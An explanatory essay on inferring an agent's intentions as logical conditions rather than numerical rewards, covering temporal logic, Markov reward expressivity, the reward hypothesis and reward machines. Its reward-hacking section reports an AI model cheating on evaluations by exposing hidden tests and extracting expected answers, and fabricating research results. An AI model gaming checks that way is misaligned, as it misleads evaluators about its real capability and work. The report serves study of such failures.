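# Inferring an agent's intentions as logical conditions rather than numerical rewards

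## Intention, intentionality and the proposal to infer them as logic

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to do from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and AI researchers want machines to do it too, so that a robot could pick up a task from a few examples or fit its own work around a colleague's. In the better-known approach, the observer looks for a numerical reward, a score that the agent's behaviour seems to maximise. The alternative is to look for a logical condition, a statement that is true of the behaviour the agent was aiming at and false of any other.

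*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot moves north, south, east or west and can sense the colour of the tile under it. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry off a wet robot. The robot must reach any yellow tile and must never touch a red one. If it has stepped on blue, it must step on brown before it goes to yellow, because it should not recharge while wet.

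Suppose that someone who does not know these rules watches the robot cross a blue tile, turn aside to a brown one, and go around the lava to a charger. The observer could easily guess that the robot is meant to reach the charger, since the path ends there. It would also be fair to guess that the robot is meant to avoid the lava, at least if a shorter way led across it. The detour to the brown tile is harder to explain. Perhaps the robot has to be dry before it charges, or perhaps it has to visit a brown tile every time, wet or not. *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality* (Jha and Rushby, 2019), which borrows the same robot, mentions a stranger reading that some of the robot's paths happen to support: the robot is supposed to get wet and then dry itself before charging. The single path described here fits all three readings equally well. A second path, on which a dry robot goes straight to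 the charger, would count against the last two.

### One word, several meanings

"Purpose" is an imprecise word, and the full title of Jha and Rushby's paper adds to the confusion by using both "intentionality" and "intentions", which philosophers distinguish.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things. A forklift driver's belief that the charger is by the loading door is about the charger, and so is her worry that the charger is broken, but neither commits her to doing anything. Franz Brentano brought the idea into philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere* and evokes a mind directed at its object like an arrow at a target.

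An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides the agent's later planning and action. If the driver intends to charge the forklift before the night shift, she will refuse to lend it out at five o'clock and start to wonder whether the charger is free. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activities over time and with one another. A wish carries no such commitment, so the driver can want the night shift to be quiet but can hardly intend it. Every intention is about something and therefore has intentionality in Brentano's sense. Beliefs, fears and many other states also have intentionality without being intentions.

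Jha and Rushby describe shared intentionality, a term from psychology, as the human ability to engage in teamwork with shared goals and plans. When the driver and a colleague move a heavy crate together, for example, they have a common goal and each fits her plans to the other's. In their paper, "intentionality" means either this ability or simply having a goal and communicating it, and has little to do with aboutness. Knowing another agent's goal is only part of acting together, since a rival who works out where the driver is heading can use that knowledge to reach the charger first.

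### From a path to a reward

A program that infers goals from behaviour usually describes that behaviour in terms of states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment, which for the robot is the tile it stands on. An action is one of the robot's four moves. On a slippery floor, a move north might succeed nine times out of ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. A model of the environment records the probability of each outcome for every state and action. In this kind of model, the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the robot got there.

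A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as going north on one tile and east on another. A trace is the finite sequence of state-action pairs from one run. The agent being watched is the demonstrator, each trace it produces is a demonstration, and the agent that tries to infer its goal is the observer. Copying the demonstrator's policy works only while the tiles stay in place, so the observer tries to infer the goal instead. If someone rearranges the tiles, "keep off the lava" still applies, but "go east on the third tile" no longer helps.

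A reward assigns a number to each state or step. For the robot, an engineer might choose plus ten for yellow, minus ten for red and zero for everything else. Maximising the total along the path would then favour reaching a charger and avoiding the lava. Later rewards often count for less than earlier ones in this total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is specified first, and the program then searches for a policy that maximises the total.

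Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from demonstrations to a reward. The observer assumes that the demonstrator was approximately maximising some unknown reward, and tries to infer what it was. Because real demonstrators make mistakes and take detours, some methods look for the reward that is most probable given all the demonstrations together. From paths that end on yellow and bend round red, such a method would tend to infer a high number for yellow and a low one for red. The result is compact, and the observer can reuse it on a grid that nobody has demonstrated.

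The robot should go to yellow tiles when it is dry but not when it is wet, yet a reward that depends only on the current tile gives yellow the same number in both cases. Such a reward, which ignores what came before, is a Markov reward. An engineer can get round this problem by adding wetness to the state, but she then has to know beforehand that wetness matters, which is one of the things the observer was trying to find out.

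### A condition with "since" in it

A specification is a condition that a whole trace, such as the robot's path, either satisfies or does not. Both papers write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Specifications are built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "the robot is on a red tile" that are true or false at each step. The operator H (for "historically") means that something has held at every step so far. The operator O (for "once") means that it has held at least once so far; Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write this operator as P. The operator S (for "since") joins two facts and means that the first has held ever since the second last did.

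In these terms, the basic task requires that the robot has always so far been off red and has at least once been on yellow. The drying rule requires that, at every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has at least once been on blue, then it has stayed off blue since it was last on brown. Anyone can check a path against this rule. A robot that goes from blue to brown to yellow satisfies it. A robot that goes straight from blue to yellow breaks it, as does one that goes from brown to blue to yellow, since that robot dried itself too early.

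An "and" joins the drying rule to the basic task, so an observer who already had one part could add the other without changing the first. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set up their experiment this way. Their robot was already programmed with the rule about lava and charging, so it had to learn only the drying rule from a human operator's five demonstrations.

### Jha and Rushby's proposal

Susmit Jha and John Rushby wrote their short paper at the Computer Science Laboratory of SRI International, a research institute in California, and presented it in March 2019 at a Stanford symposium on conscious AI systems. The symposium was an unusual venue for a paper on temporal logic. Antonio Chella and David Gamez's report on the meeting, in AI Magazine's *Symposium Reports*, lists Jha's talk on shared intentionality alongside talks on inner speech in a robot and on artificial pain. Chella, Gamez,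 Lincoln and colleagues (2018) edited the proceedings, *Towards Conscious AI Systems*, which went online in December 2018. Jha and Rushby posted the paper separately in July 2022.

They describe the mind as having two levels, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. The lower level is unconscious and opaque. It can produce novel and complicated plans, but these are patterns of chemical and electrical activity that one person cannot pass to another. The upper level reasons about short descriptions made of symbols or concepts. Teamwork needs both levels. In the paper's running story, Alice's lower level comes up with a plan, and she abstracts a concise description from it. She conveys the description to Bob by demonstration, mime or language, and Bob turns it back into something his own lower level can act on.

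Demonstration is unusual because Alice may be able to demonstrate a task without having any description of it. People say, "I cannot explain it, but I can show you how to do it." The observer then has to form the description, and Jha and Rushby add that the observer may be Alice herself, rehearsing the task in her mind and describing what she does. They would like AI agents also to infer goals both from the behaviour of others and from that of their own lower-level machinery. In such an agent, a neural network might supply the lower level and automated reasoning the upper one. On this view, classical inverse reinforcement learning passes an opaque representation from one lower level to another, whereas a logical specification is something the upper level can use.

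Jha and Rushby link these ideas to a thesis about consciousness. They think that most theories propose a mechanism for consciousness without explaining its purpose, and they postulate that this purpose is to make shared intentionality possible. They then identify consciousness with the upper level. They call this a speculation and hope that AI systems might help to confirm or refute it, though the grid of coloured tiles does neither. The inference method does not depend on the thesis. It needs a model of the environment, a set of demonstrations and a stock of candidate conditions, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe it without appealing to consciousness.

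Jha and Rushby object to numerical rewards for two reasons. First, the numbers lack logical structure, which makes them hard to reason over. A table of scores doesn't directly show whether the robot's goal permits recharging after a walk through water, and a neural network that outputs scores is even harder to interpret. Second, an observer who learns one reward from demonstrations of reaching the charger and another from demonstrations of drying off may have no principled way to combine them into a reward for doing both properly.

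They seem to overstate the problem when they write that an agent "cannot" combine separately learned rewards to perform two tasks in a coordinated way. The earlier paper makes the weaker and more defensible claim that combining them remains ad hoc for many classes of reward. It cites methods that handle some cases of "do both" and "do either", but warns that these methods do not guarantee that the agent will follow safety rules such as staying out of the lava. Neither complaint implies that a reward predicts behaviour badly. The dispute is about whether an agent can do much with an inferred reward other than maximise it.

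Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, had been extracting logical specifications from examples of behaviour for years. Jha, who had worked on some of these methods, and Rushby write that the results are not robust to noise and that the methods rely on an "oracle", a source of examples that covers everything the specification allows. People handing over a glass of water or crossing a street don't provide such complete examples. Inverse reinforcement learning could already handle imperfect demonstrations, so the proposal is to keep its probabilistic treatment of the demonstrator but infer a logical condition instead of a reward function.

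The paper then poses three questions. How can Alice infer the logical specification behind a set of demonstrations, whether they are Bob's or her own? How can she find and correct a gap between her intention and the specification Bob has inferred from her behaviour? And how can she get Bob to produce behaviour that settles her remaining doubts about his intention? The robot example shows why the last two questions arise. If every demonstration happens to avoid the water, an observer will learn the rules about lava and charging but have no evidence for the drying rule. A few paths through the water would supply that evidence, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

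Jha and Rushby (2019) take their answer to the question about inference from work that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, including Jha, presented in 2018 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) continued that work with a different way of estimating how probable each specification is. Jha and Rushby add the exchange between Alice and Bob, which they work through as a scenario on the same grid without reporting measurements. They acknowledge that the approach is limited to behaviour that can be recorded as a trace over time and intentions that temporal logic can express. Their examples of tasks that do not fit easily are proving theorems and writing a mystery novel.

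## What a numerical reward fails to convey

Jha and Rushby objected that numerical rewards are hard to reason over and hard to combine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that the usual kind of reward ignores history, and that a learned reward can produce bad behaviour after a small change in the environment. All four objections concern what an observer can know or do after inferring a reward, so showing that a reward produces good behaviour in one environment does not refute them.

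A reward can fail to convey a purpose for two reasons. It may be that no reward of the permitted kind can express the purpose, in which case a richer notation is needed. Or a suitable reward may exist, but the designer has written down a different one or the observer has inferred a different one. Switching to logic may not help with this second problem, which calls for better numbers, since people can write down the wrong logical condition too.

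### History

Critics are right that Markov rewards cannot capture history missing from the state, but defenders of rewards reply that the state should include that history. For the drying rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two extra yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has recharged while wet. A reward that depends only on the present state can then penalise recharging while wet.

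An observer who doesn't yet know the rule has to allow for many such facts. Each one can double the number of states, so allowing for ten can multiply it by 1,024. This growth, known as the curse of history, is a much bigger problem for inference than for design, because every candidate goal may depend on a different part of the past. Reward machines, small automata that track the relevant events and issue rewards accordingly, keep the extra memory small, but someone still has to find the right automaton.

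The objection is about memory and has little to do with numbers. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues themselves describe a specification as a reward of 1 for every trace that satisfies the condition and 0 for every other trace. So a numerical reward can express the drying rule if it depends on the whole trace.

### Combination

Suppose an observer learns two rewards separately. Demonstrations of charging lead to a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, where the run ends. Demonstrations of keeping off lava lead to a reward of minus 1 for each red tile. Both are sensible, and the obvious way to combine them is to add them. The robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per move, so a reward two moves away is multiplied by 0.81.

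The direct route crosses lava on the first move and reaches the charger on the second. The other route avoids the lava but takes longer. The table gives the discounted totals when the observer multiplies the lava reward by different weights.

| Weight on the lava reward | Length of the way round | Total for the direct route | Total for the way round | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 moves | 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2 | 5.3 | Across the lava |
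| 5 | 6 moves | 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6 | 5.3 | Way round |
| 5 | 20 moves | 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6 | 1.2 | Across the lava |

On the grid with the six-move detour, the robot's choice switches at a weight of about 3.1. But when the lava reward is considered alone, any plan that is best at a weight of 1 is also best at a weight of 5. An observer therefore can't infer the weight from separate demonstrations of avoiding lava and charging, and needs other evidence, such as demonstrations in which the two aims compete.

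An engineer might make the lava penalty very large. In this example, any weight above 9 is enough, because crossing the lava then gives a negative total. This is less reliable on a slippery floor. If the way round carries even a small risk of sliding onto a red tile, a large enough penalty makes standing still the best plan.

A logical "and" needs no such weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it as the smaller of the two scores, so a trace earns 1 only if it satisfies both conditions. A robot that maximises its chance of earning 1 would take the detour in all three rows of the table. It would also set off across the slippery floor, since it can't reach the charger by standing still. However, a detour of six moves would score the same as one of six hundred unless someone added a time limit.

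### A change in the surroundings

To illustrate the claim that numerical rewards are brittle, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes no more than the demonstrations require, to their coloured grid without the water and drying tiles. The learned reward could depend on whether the robot was on lava, on a charger, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward went round the lava and eventually recharged.

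They then removed the charging tile at the top left and kept everything else the same, including the reward and the discount factor. On the new grid, the path with the highest discounted total enters the lava, although a safe path to a charger still exists. With a discount factor of 0.69, a reward ten moves away counts for only about 2 per cent of its value, so a change in distance can easily outweigh the rewards assigned to the tiles.

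This reward was badly fitted, but a different reward could have captured the purpose. The robot can recognise both lava and chargers from the tile it is standing on, and a heavier penalty for lava should have kept it safe on both grids. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that one could look for a discount factor that avoids the problem, but object that a person would then have to supervise each change of scene, which defeats the point of learning the task automatically. Their objection seems fair, because the learned penalty was large enough on the grid where the demonstrations were made, and the demonstrations did not show how large it would have to be elsewhere.

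The comparison with logic is somewhat uneven because the robot in the main experiment started out with the rule about lava, whereas the reward learner had to infer from the demonstrations how bad lava was. The example also uses only one pair of grids, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### Something to reason over

The reward alone doesn't show whether the robot's goal allows it to cross lava to save time, because the answer also depends on the grid and the discount factor. With the weight of 5 in the table above, crossing is ruled out if the way round takes six moves but allowed if it takes twenty. The condition "always off red" forbids crossing lava on every grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used this property when they had a solver for logical formulas work out which candidate conditions imply which others. The results stay valid on any grid that uses the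 same basic facts.

Jha and Rushby have a strong case here if they mean reasoning about what a goal permits, forbids or implies. But a reward does support reasoning about trade-offs. From the same weight of 5, we can calculate that the robot will accept a way round of at most nine moves. A person planning to work next to the robot might find that more useful than a rule.

Some purposes are also matters of degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that "run as fast as possible" cannot be translated directly into a yes-or-no condition. They suggest replacing it with "win the race". If the runner risks losing at every step, the best way to win is to run as fast as possible. This produces the right behaviour only because the runner could lose, so it doesn't work for a jogger who wants to run fast on an empty track.

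### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The lava example could have turned out differently with other numbers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) looks for tasks that no choice of numbers could express. It imagines Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns to maximise whatever reward she gives him. Jha and Rushby's story uses the same names, but their Alice gives demonstrations instead of writing rewards. Abel and colleagues separate what Alice's task is from how she expresses it to Bob, and suggest treating reward as a means of expression.

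Alice's task can take three forms. She may name a set of acceptable policies. She may rank policies, marking some as excellent and others as dangerous and leaving the rest unranked. Or she may rank traces of a fixed length. For example, she could ask the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer goal within twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

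The simplest case needs only two states and two actions. A robot moves back and forth between the left and right shelves of a shop, putting either apples or pears on each. It visits both shelves whatever it puts out. The manager wants one shelf of each fruit and doesn't mind which shelf holds which. Two of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable, apples left and pears right or the reverse. To capture the task, a reward must make both of these optimal and the other two worse.

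Suppose some Markov reward did so. Since "apples left, pears right" and "pears left, apples right" are both optimal, either fruit is an optimal choice on either shelf. But any policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is itself optimal, so the two policies that the manager rejects, filling both shelves with apples and filling both with pears, are optimal too.

No Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value. A Markov reward assigns four scores, one for each fruit on each shelf. The two acceptable policies together use each score once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total, which would be impossible if both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones.

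The manager could reward just one arrangement, since "apples left, pears right" is easy to write as a reward. Her shelves would be properly stocked, but someone who inferred her purpose from that reward would think that apples belong on the left, and might rearrange a display that was already acceptable. She could instead include the contents of the other shelf in the state, as in the wet robot example.

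The same difficulty arises when an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four. Abel and colleagues also give a case that seems less troubling, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward he receives can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, taking 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies don't much resemble human purposes, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real tasks have no suitable reward.

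Abel and colleagues also give Alice an efficient method for finding a suitable reward, or establishing that none exists, given a task and a full description of the environment. She needs the description because, as they prove, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This is a stronger form of the brittleness charge than the lava example, where one well-chosen reward could have worked in both grids.

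### Several aims, risk and what remains possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. They apply this stricter test to three classes of task.

The first class involves several objectives, each with its own reward. A single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to minimise contact with lava first and to use charging only to break ties. However heavy the lava penalty, some pair of policies will differ so little in lava contact and so much in charging that the weighted sum ranks them in the wrong order. The only exceptions are trivial, such as when both rewards already rank all policies in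 the same order. A heavy penalty may still put the right policy at the top, so this result matters less to an engineer who cares only about the best policy than to one who expects the robot to learn imperfectly.

Numerical rewards can also fail to convey an agent's attitude to risk. Given a choice between 5 units for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an agent that maximises its expected total will gamble, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often describe a cautious agent by making each extra unit count for less, for instance by taking the square root of the total. The certain option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express this caution for all conceivable traces, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all those traces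 alike, the totals from one are the totals from the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, which doesn't change any choice between gambles. A suitable reward may still exist in a particular environment where many of the traces cannot occur.

Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. The agent need not go back, but it must not pass through a one-way door. On a known grid, an engineer can list the tiles from which there is no way back and penalise each of them, but that list would be wrong on another grid. No single reward captures a modal task in every environment, except where the task's dependence on what the agent could do makes no real difference.

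These results are evidence against Markov rewards, but not all of them are evidence for logic. As Skalse and Abate note, linear temporal logic, the family to which Jha and Rushby's notation belongs, can describe only what actually happens. Expressing "always able to return" requires a logic of branching possibilities, such as computation tree logic. A yes-or-no condition on traces can handle the examples of the two shelves and the single direction of travel, but by itself it doesn't rank avoiding lava above charging when the robot cannot fully achieve both.

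### The reward hypothesis

The case for rewards rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what goals and purposes are taken to mean. If a goal is just one fixed policy without memory, the hypothesis is easily true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a designer can give plus 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and minus 1 otherwise. An observer learns little from such a reward, because it only repeats the policy.

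In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use a richer idea of a goal, treating it as a set of preferences among histories and among lotteries whose outcomes are histories. They show that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

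- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

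The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues add, concerns time. Take two possible histories and put the same step in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may stay the same or shrink by a factor that depends on the step, but it may not reverse, and indifference may not turn into preference. When all five axioms hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with history h is

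u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The drying rule breaks the fifth axiom. For a robot that starts dry, "brown, then yellow" and "yellow" are equally acceptable. After a blue tile, only "brown, then yellow" is acceptable, so adding the same first step to both creates a preference between them. The shop manager prefers pears on the right after apples on the left, but this preference reverses after pears on the left.

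Without the fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee that a numerical reward exists, provided that it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises or lowers the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent may need to remember the whole history to compute it. Still, this result is a good reason to think that numbers as such can express a purpose like the drying rule.

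A richer state can also accommodate some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which makes the total 1 every time. The agent can follow that plan only if its state includes the first result.

Other purposes conflict with the first four axioms, and adding memory does not resolve the conflict. An absolute ban on lava breaks continuity. Suppose a robot prefers charging safely to standing still, and standing still to touching lava. If it accepts no risk of lava, no lottery between charging and lava is exactly as good as standing still. A limit on averages can break independence. Suppose a taxi should go as fast as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. A fast plan that uses 12 units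 is then worse than a slow one that uses 9. Mixing each plan equally with a very frugal one that uses 4 lowers the averages to 8 and 6.5. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with the fast plan is now better.

The problem may lie with the axioms or with the goals. An absolute ban is arguably a flawed goal, since on a slippery floor it would keep the robot from ever leaving its tile. The completeness axiom, which requires that any two outcomes be comparable, seems easier to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible case. A judge may have no settled view of how much of one to give up for the other.

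The logical approach also faces these questions. A robot that maximises its chance of satisfying a specification maximises the expected value of a score of 1 or 0, so its preferences also obey the first four axioms. They differ from the preferences a Markov reward can express only on the fifth axiom. In planning, a specification is therefore one kind of history-dependent reward, chosen because people and programs can break it into parts.

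For an observer, the axioms are assumptions about the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate write that most reward-learning methods try to fit a Markov reward to their data, and that the assumption behind this is wrong in many situations. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give users of inverse reinforcement learning a similar warning. If no Markov reward can express the demonstrator's purpose, the method may still return some reward, and the observer could easily mistake it for that purpose.

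### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It is common in current systems and seems to be strong evidence against numerical rewards. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

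The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI's documentation for the model also acknowledges cheating, along with fabricated research results.

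This case shows that a model can earn a high score without fulfilling the purpose behind it. It does not show what the model had learned to maximise, because the scores came from an evaluation and METR does not describe the rewards that OpenAI used in training. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The gap comes from a badly written score. A reward can express "solve the task without exploiting the test environment", and METR in effect applied such a rule whenever it marked a detected cheat as a failure. Switching from numbers to logic would not have closed the gap, because the score for each attempt was already a yes or a no. A program that has stolen the answers satisfies the specification "the submission passes the hidden tests". A better specification would add that the agent has never looked at the tests. This is easy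 to write with the operators for "always so far" and "not", but it is hard to build a detector that determines, at each step, whether the agent is looking.

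## A goal written as a condition on whole histories

Whether a robot has kept off the lava, or an agent has never looked at the hidden tests, depends on everything that happened during the run. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore define a specification as any set of traces, where a trace is a sequence of state-action pairs of a fixed length, say twenty steps. "Never touch red" is the set of traces in which no step is on a red tile. The set of all traces is the condition that every trace satisfies, the empty set is the condition that none does, and "not" turns a set into the set of all traces outside it.

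Most of these sets are far too large to list. A grid of 25 tiles with four moves has 100 state-action pairs, so there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of twenty steps. A formula is a short way to specify one of these sets.

Read as a reward, a specification scores each complete trace as 1 or 0, so the logical connectives become arithmetic. If A and B are the scores that two specifications give to the same trace, then:

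- "A and B" is min(A, B).
- "A or B" is max(A, B).
- "If A then B" is max(1 − A, B).

"If A then B" is 0 only when A is 1 and B is 0, so any trace that fails A satisfies it automatically. A robot that never charges, for example, cannot break the drying rule. This does no harm if another condition requires the robot to charge, but a robot whose only goal is the drying rule could satisfy it by standing still.

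### Checking a path against the drying rule

For checking a path by hand, it helps to turn the definitions of H, O and S into rules that look back only one step:

- H a holds now if a holds now and H a held at the previous step.
- O a holds now if a holds now or O a held at the previous step.
- a S b holds now if b holds now, or if a holds now and a S b held at the previous step.

Before the first step, H a counts as true and the other two count as false. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the last step.

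With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if-then", the drying rule is

H((yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

On each of the four paths below, the robot reaches yellow only at the last step. At every earlier step the "if" part is false, so the if-then holds, and only the last step can break the rule.

| Path | yellow ∧ O blue, at the last step | ¬blue S brown, at the last step | Drying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
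| blue, brown, yellow | true | true | satisfied |
| blue, yellow | true | false | violated |
| brown, blue, yellow | true | false | violated |
| yellow | false | false | satisfied |

On the third path, the brown tile makes "¬blue S brown" true at the first step. At the second step the robot is on blue, so the condition becomes false. At the third step the robot is off blue again, but the condition stays false because it was false one step earlier. Only another visit to brown could make it true again. The condition is also false on the fourth path, but it doesn't matter there because the robot has never been on blue.

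The H at the front makes a violation permanent. If a robot goes from blue to yellow, then to brown and back to yellow, it is dry the second time it charges. Its path still fails, because the if-then condition was false at the second step.

In some logics, "a since b" is also true when b has never happened and a has always held. The drying rule means the same under either convention, because a robot that has been on blue has not always been off it.

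### The memory that a rule needs

Each temporal operator looks back only one step, so checking a formula requires remembering one yes or no per operator. The drying rule has three operators and therefore eight possible combinations, but most of the distinctions between them don't affect what happens next. The checker only needs to know whether the robot is dry, is wet, or has already broken the rule. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive, can keep track of this. It starts in the state Dry.

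| Present state | Next state on blue | Next state on brown | Next state on yellow | Next state on any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Broken | Wet |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A path satisfies the drying rule if it ends in Dry or Wet. Tracking whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged while wet would give four combinations, but three states are enough because once the robot has recharged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is still wet.

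Suppose the robot's state includes both its tile and the automaton's state, as in "third tile, Wet". The next tile depends on the current tile and the move, and the next automaton state depends on the current one and the colour of the next tile, so the next pair depends only on the current pair and the move. A reward of minus 1 for entering Broken, and 0 otherwise, is a Markov reward on these pairs. Its undiscounted total is 0 for a path that satisfies the rule and minus 1 for a path that violates it. On a grid of 25 tiles, this increases the number of states from 25 to 75.

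If a designer knows what the agent has to remember, and that memory is finite, a reward on a state that includes the memory can express anything about runs of a fixed length that logic can. Logic adds structure, which makes the rule easier to reuse and combine.

An observer, however, doesn't know which automaton to use. Suppose the real rule is that the robot must visit a brown tile before charging, whether the robot is wet or dry. The automaton for this rule also has three states, but they are "no brown yet", "brown visited" and "broken". If the observer starts by adding Dry and Wet to the state and then fits a reward to it, she has already assumed that water matters, and finding better reward values won't correct that assumption.

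### Reward machines

A reward machine combines an automaton with numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states, including a starting state and possibly some terminal ones, with two rules. One rule gives the next state from the current state and the atomic propositions that are true at that step, and the other gives the reward. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true after each move.

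In the running example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent picks up the coffee, then moves to its second. Reaching the office in the second state earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

Pairing environment states with machine states works for every reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the rewards may depend on history over environment states alone, but are Markov over the pairs. A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. More states let the reward depend on the past, as long as a finite number of regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences, can describe the differences between histories that affect the reward.

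A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, so it can't base a robot's reward on how many times the robot has crossed the water. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward machines to pushdown automata, which have a stack as additional memory.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that finite automata can also express some conditions that the usual temporal logic for finite traces cannot, and that a similar limit applies to the logic's past-only version. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether the robot has crossed water an even number of times, but no single formula can do so for runs of every length. Every formula, however, has an equivalent automaton. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though Umili and colleagues say that it is often quite small in practice.

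Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines so that a reinforcement learner could use the structure of its reward function. Usually the learner has to discover the reward by trial and error, even though somebody programmed the function. If it has access to the machine, it can learn from each step several times. For example, from one move onto a yellow tile, it can work out what would have followed if it had been dry and what would have followed if it had been wet. In their experiments, methods that used the machine's structure needed less experience and found better policies.

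### Degree, risk and speed

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe an agent that must find equipment, mine some ore and take it to market while avoiding traps. In a simple version, the reward machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. A single yes-or-no condition can count either metal as success, or only platinum, but it can't count both as success and still rank platinum above gold.

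The condition also can't rank failures. Once the robot has touched one red tile, every way of continuing scores 0, so "always off red" gives it no reason to leave the red tiles. A designer could add a deadline or a limit on the number of red tiles, but this only moves the cut-off. With a deadline of twenty moves, arriving after five is no better than arriving after twenty, and arriving after twenty-one is as bad as never arriving. A specification also can't express that staying dry is worth three extra moves and no more, because it can only require the robot to stay dry or leave it free to get wet.

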